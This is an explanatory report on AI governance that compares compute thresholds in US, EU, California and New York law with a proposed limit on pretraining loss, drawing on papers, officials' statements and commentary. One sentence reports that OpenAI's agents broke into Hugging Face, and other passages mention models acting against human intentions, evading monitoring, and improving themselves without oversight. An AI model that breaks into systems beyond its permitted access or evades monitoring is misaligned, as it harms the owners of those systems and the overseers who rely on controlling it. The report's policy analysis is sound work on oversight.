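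The 2022 formula accounts for the number of training tokens but not their quality. Patel and Han (2026) tested the effect of quality in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a publicly known training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data raised performance as much as using 12 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in recipes raised it as much as using 3.7 times as much.

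If the two gains multiply, a 2025 training run could match a 2019 run that used about 44 times as much compute. The experiments used a ten-millionth of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so the figures may not hold for frontier models. But they suggest that legislators who took only the lesson about compute from the 2022 study overlooked much of what determines a model's ability.

### Compute thresholds in law

Four important laws or orders have used a compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties.

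| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$ | Tell the federal government about training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | $10^{25}$ | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | $10^{26}$ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
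| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025) | $10^{26}$ | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American order gave no reason for choosing $10^{26}$, which it set as a default until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions to replace it. The order also set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which shows that its drafters considered the same amount of compute more worrying in some fields than in others.

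The recitals of the EU AI Act, which give the reasons for its rules, describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. They add that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risks. The Commission may change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

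These texts still use parameter counts. The American order defined the models it covered as having at least tens of billions of parameters, but this added almost nothing to the compute test, since a model with 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion training tokens to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. The EU's recitals treat a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties. In 2025 the Commission's guidelines converted that sign into a compute figure of $10^{23}$ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size would produce a model of about 29 billion parameters, so the two figures correspond only if the model is heavily overtrained. The EU also lets the Commission consider the size and quality of the training data, but no law in the table has a data threshold.

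Legal compute thresholds depend only loosely on the scaling laws. They are based on the assumption that more compute usually brings more ability, which would be true under either the 2020 or the 2022 formula and doesn't depend on any exponent. The formulas also don't identify a dangerous amount of compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the loss falls smoothly from about 1.91 for a compute-optimal run at the EU's threshold to about 1.88 for one at California's, so the curve gives no reason to set a threshold at any particular point between them.

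### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute correlates with ability and risk, that developers can measure it, and that regulators can learn of it before a model exists and verify it from outside the company. They also argue that a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model. Since compute is expensive, a high threshold does not affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to identify models that need closer scrutiny, and to decide on safety measures from tests of what those models can do.

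Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and changeable to justify a fixed threshold. Small recent models often outperform large older ones, and developers can improve a model after pretraining with little extra training compute. It can also be unclear which compute to count, for example when one model is trained on text written by another. Hooker recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill with a $10^{26}$ threshold, writing that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

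Overtraining weakens the link between compute and ability. Suppose a developer trains a compute-optimal model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. By the corrected formula, a model half that size could reach the same loss with about a third more compute, or $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The EU would presume systemic risk only in the smaller model, although the two are about equally capable. This error has an advantage, because the smaller model spreads more easily. But a developer could avoid the rule by training the larger model instead and paying more to run it.

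Post-training is a bigger problem for laws that count training compute. California's law includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's recitals take a similar approach. This prevents a company from leaving a large reinforcement learning run out of its total. However, the same amount of compute may add more or less ability in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Neither law counts the compute a model uses when it reasons at length for a user.

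Better methods make a fixed compute threshold less useful every year. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given loss fell about 25-fold in the 37 months after the American order. A model that would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP in October 2023 would need about $4 \times 10^{24}$ by late November 2026, below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough, since the study's uncertainty range runs from a 6-fold to a 170-fold fall.

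Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP suggests that this has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that reliance on the $10^{26}$ threshold had left this incident outside regulation. McCandlish said Anthropic had regarded $10^{26}$ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended $10^{25}$ for large developers since June 2026. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most of them. Its position deserves some credence because it is arguing for a stricter rule on itself, although outsiders can't check the compute figures.

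Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 27 months of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, after which regulators would have to lower it again. McCandlish also wants regulators to look beyond single training runs and consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The disclosure is a larger problem for treaties that depend on monitoring computing clusters. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that one such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including post-training, smaller clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan's designers expected. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish spoke only of most models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable,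 may well have used more. If so, a monitor could still find the most capable models by their compute for now, but would miss some that were nearly as capable.

Most of Hooker's evidence counts against using a fixed threshold as a measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler don't recommend that use either. It is harder to say whether compute is still good enough as a first filter. In 2023 a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations was above every known model and could be expected to cover the next generation. By late 2026 it was missing some frontier models. If regulators lowered the threshold and updated it often, they would cover more of these models but would also have to examine many ordinary ones.

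### A limit on loss

Pachocki proposes basing limits on loss, which measures what the training compute achieved, instead of on the amount of compute. He thinks most techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of text. He argues that loss has stayed informative, unlike benchmarks, which stop being so as models improve. Each developer could therefore adopt common limits on loss and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

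Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the proposed limits would be based only partly on loss, and Kaplan also says they would use other measurements. Altman supported the proposal and linked it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies agreed to set safety standards. Abu-Fadel cautions that his support doesn't make the proposal OpenAI's policy.

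A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because it accounts for better algorithms and data. If a developer halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, then trains a better model with the same compute budget, it gets closer to a loss limit but no closer to a compute threshold. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, called loss a much better basis than compute for this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Both comments appear in Don't Worry About the Vase.

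The disadvantage of a limit on loss is that a developer knows a run's compute in advance but has to predict its loss. The scaling laws are best suited to this kind of prediction. A developer could forecast the final loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and stop the large run early if its loss was about to cross the limit.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

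Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which come from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

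Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make their loss look worse by changing the training method in ways that don't weaken the model. Ivanov gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A developer could do this more subtly by taking 5% off every probability its model assigns and spreading that 5% evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model would still rank the possible next tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about $-\ln 0.95$, or 0.05, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. An inspector with access to the model could detect a trick this simple, but might not detect one built into training. By contrast, a developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold usually has to accept a less capable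 model.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic uses several thousand training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Drawing on the same reply, Lorica adds that companies could spend a pause finding better training methods. They might improve very quickly when the limit rose, much as OpenAI may have done in 2026 after almost three years of slow progress in pretraining.

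Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, presents Kaplan's reply as a judgment that the brake would not work. Kaplan says, more mildly, that a complete system would need to mitigate the drawbacks. His objection about reinforcement learning is strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measures.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover things that loss does not, but they are harder to quantify. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing 1.3 to 3 times faster at Anthropic, a range too wide to have shown whether the company had crossed a limit of 2 times. Lorica also wants to track how much of model development is done by AI, and asks whether people are getting better at monitoring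 AI systems.

### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to measure how much models can improve when their loss stays the same. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the progress (95% range 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued without any reduction in loss.

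If the same held for the leading laboratories, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov considers it far from certain that it does. He studied only 19 models, and their developers were free to improve pretraining and post-training together. Under a limit, developers would probably move researchers and computing power to post-training, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster than in his data. He notes that halving the speed might still be better than doing nothing.

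In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), the blogger Andrew O'Shei doubts that loss is the right thing to limit. He argues that it doesn't correlate cleanly with real-world risk, because it can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. He would have developers test in isolated environments whether models complete dangerous tasks and stay within their permissions. Such tests address the danger more directly, but developers can run them only once they have a model, whereas they can forecast loss before the large training run begins.

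### Comparing laboratories

Several companies can share a limit only if they measure loss on a common scale. OpenAI and Anthropic don't, because they use different text and different units. Faisal reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

O'Shei objects that loss also depends on the tokeniser and vocabulary. Measuring loss per byte, as DeepMind did for Gopher and Chinchilla, solves this part of the problem. Choosing the text is harder. In Ivanov's data, losses on single datasets sometimes agreed less well than losses on broad mixtures. A shared test would therefore need a broad mixture, and the text would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would lower its loss without improving its model.

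Don't Worry About the Vase suggests starting without a common scale, because at first the change between a company's successive models matters most. Each company could then promise not to reduce its own loss by more than a certain percentage. But equal percentages would preserve the existing ranking, so companies that are behind would have little reason to agree.

Abu-Fadel notes that Pachocki names neither a limit nor a safety milestone, and that nobody has explained who would check compliance. An outside inspector would need access to each company's pretrained models, including unreleased ones. The companies would also have to agree quickly if they wanted to set the limit just below the loss of current models. At the rate METR measured for 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732, the figure for its unreleased model, to 0.70 in about two and a half months.
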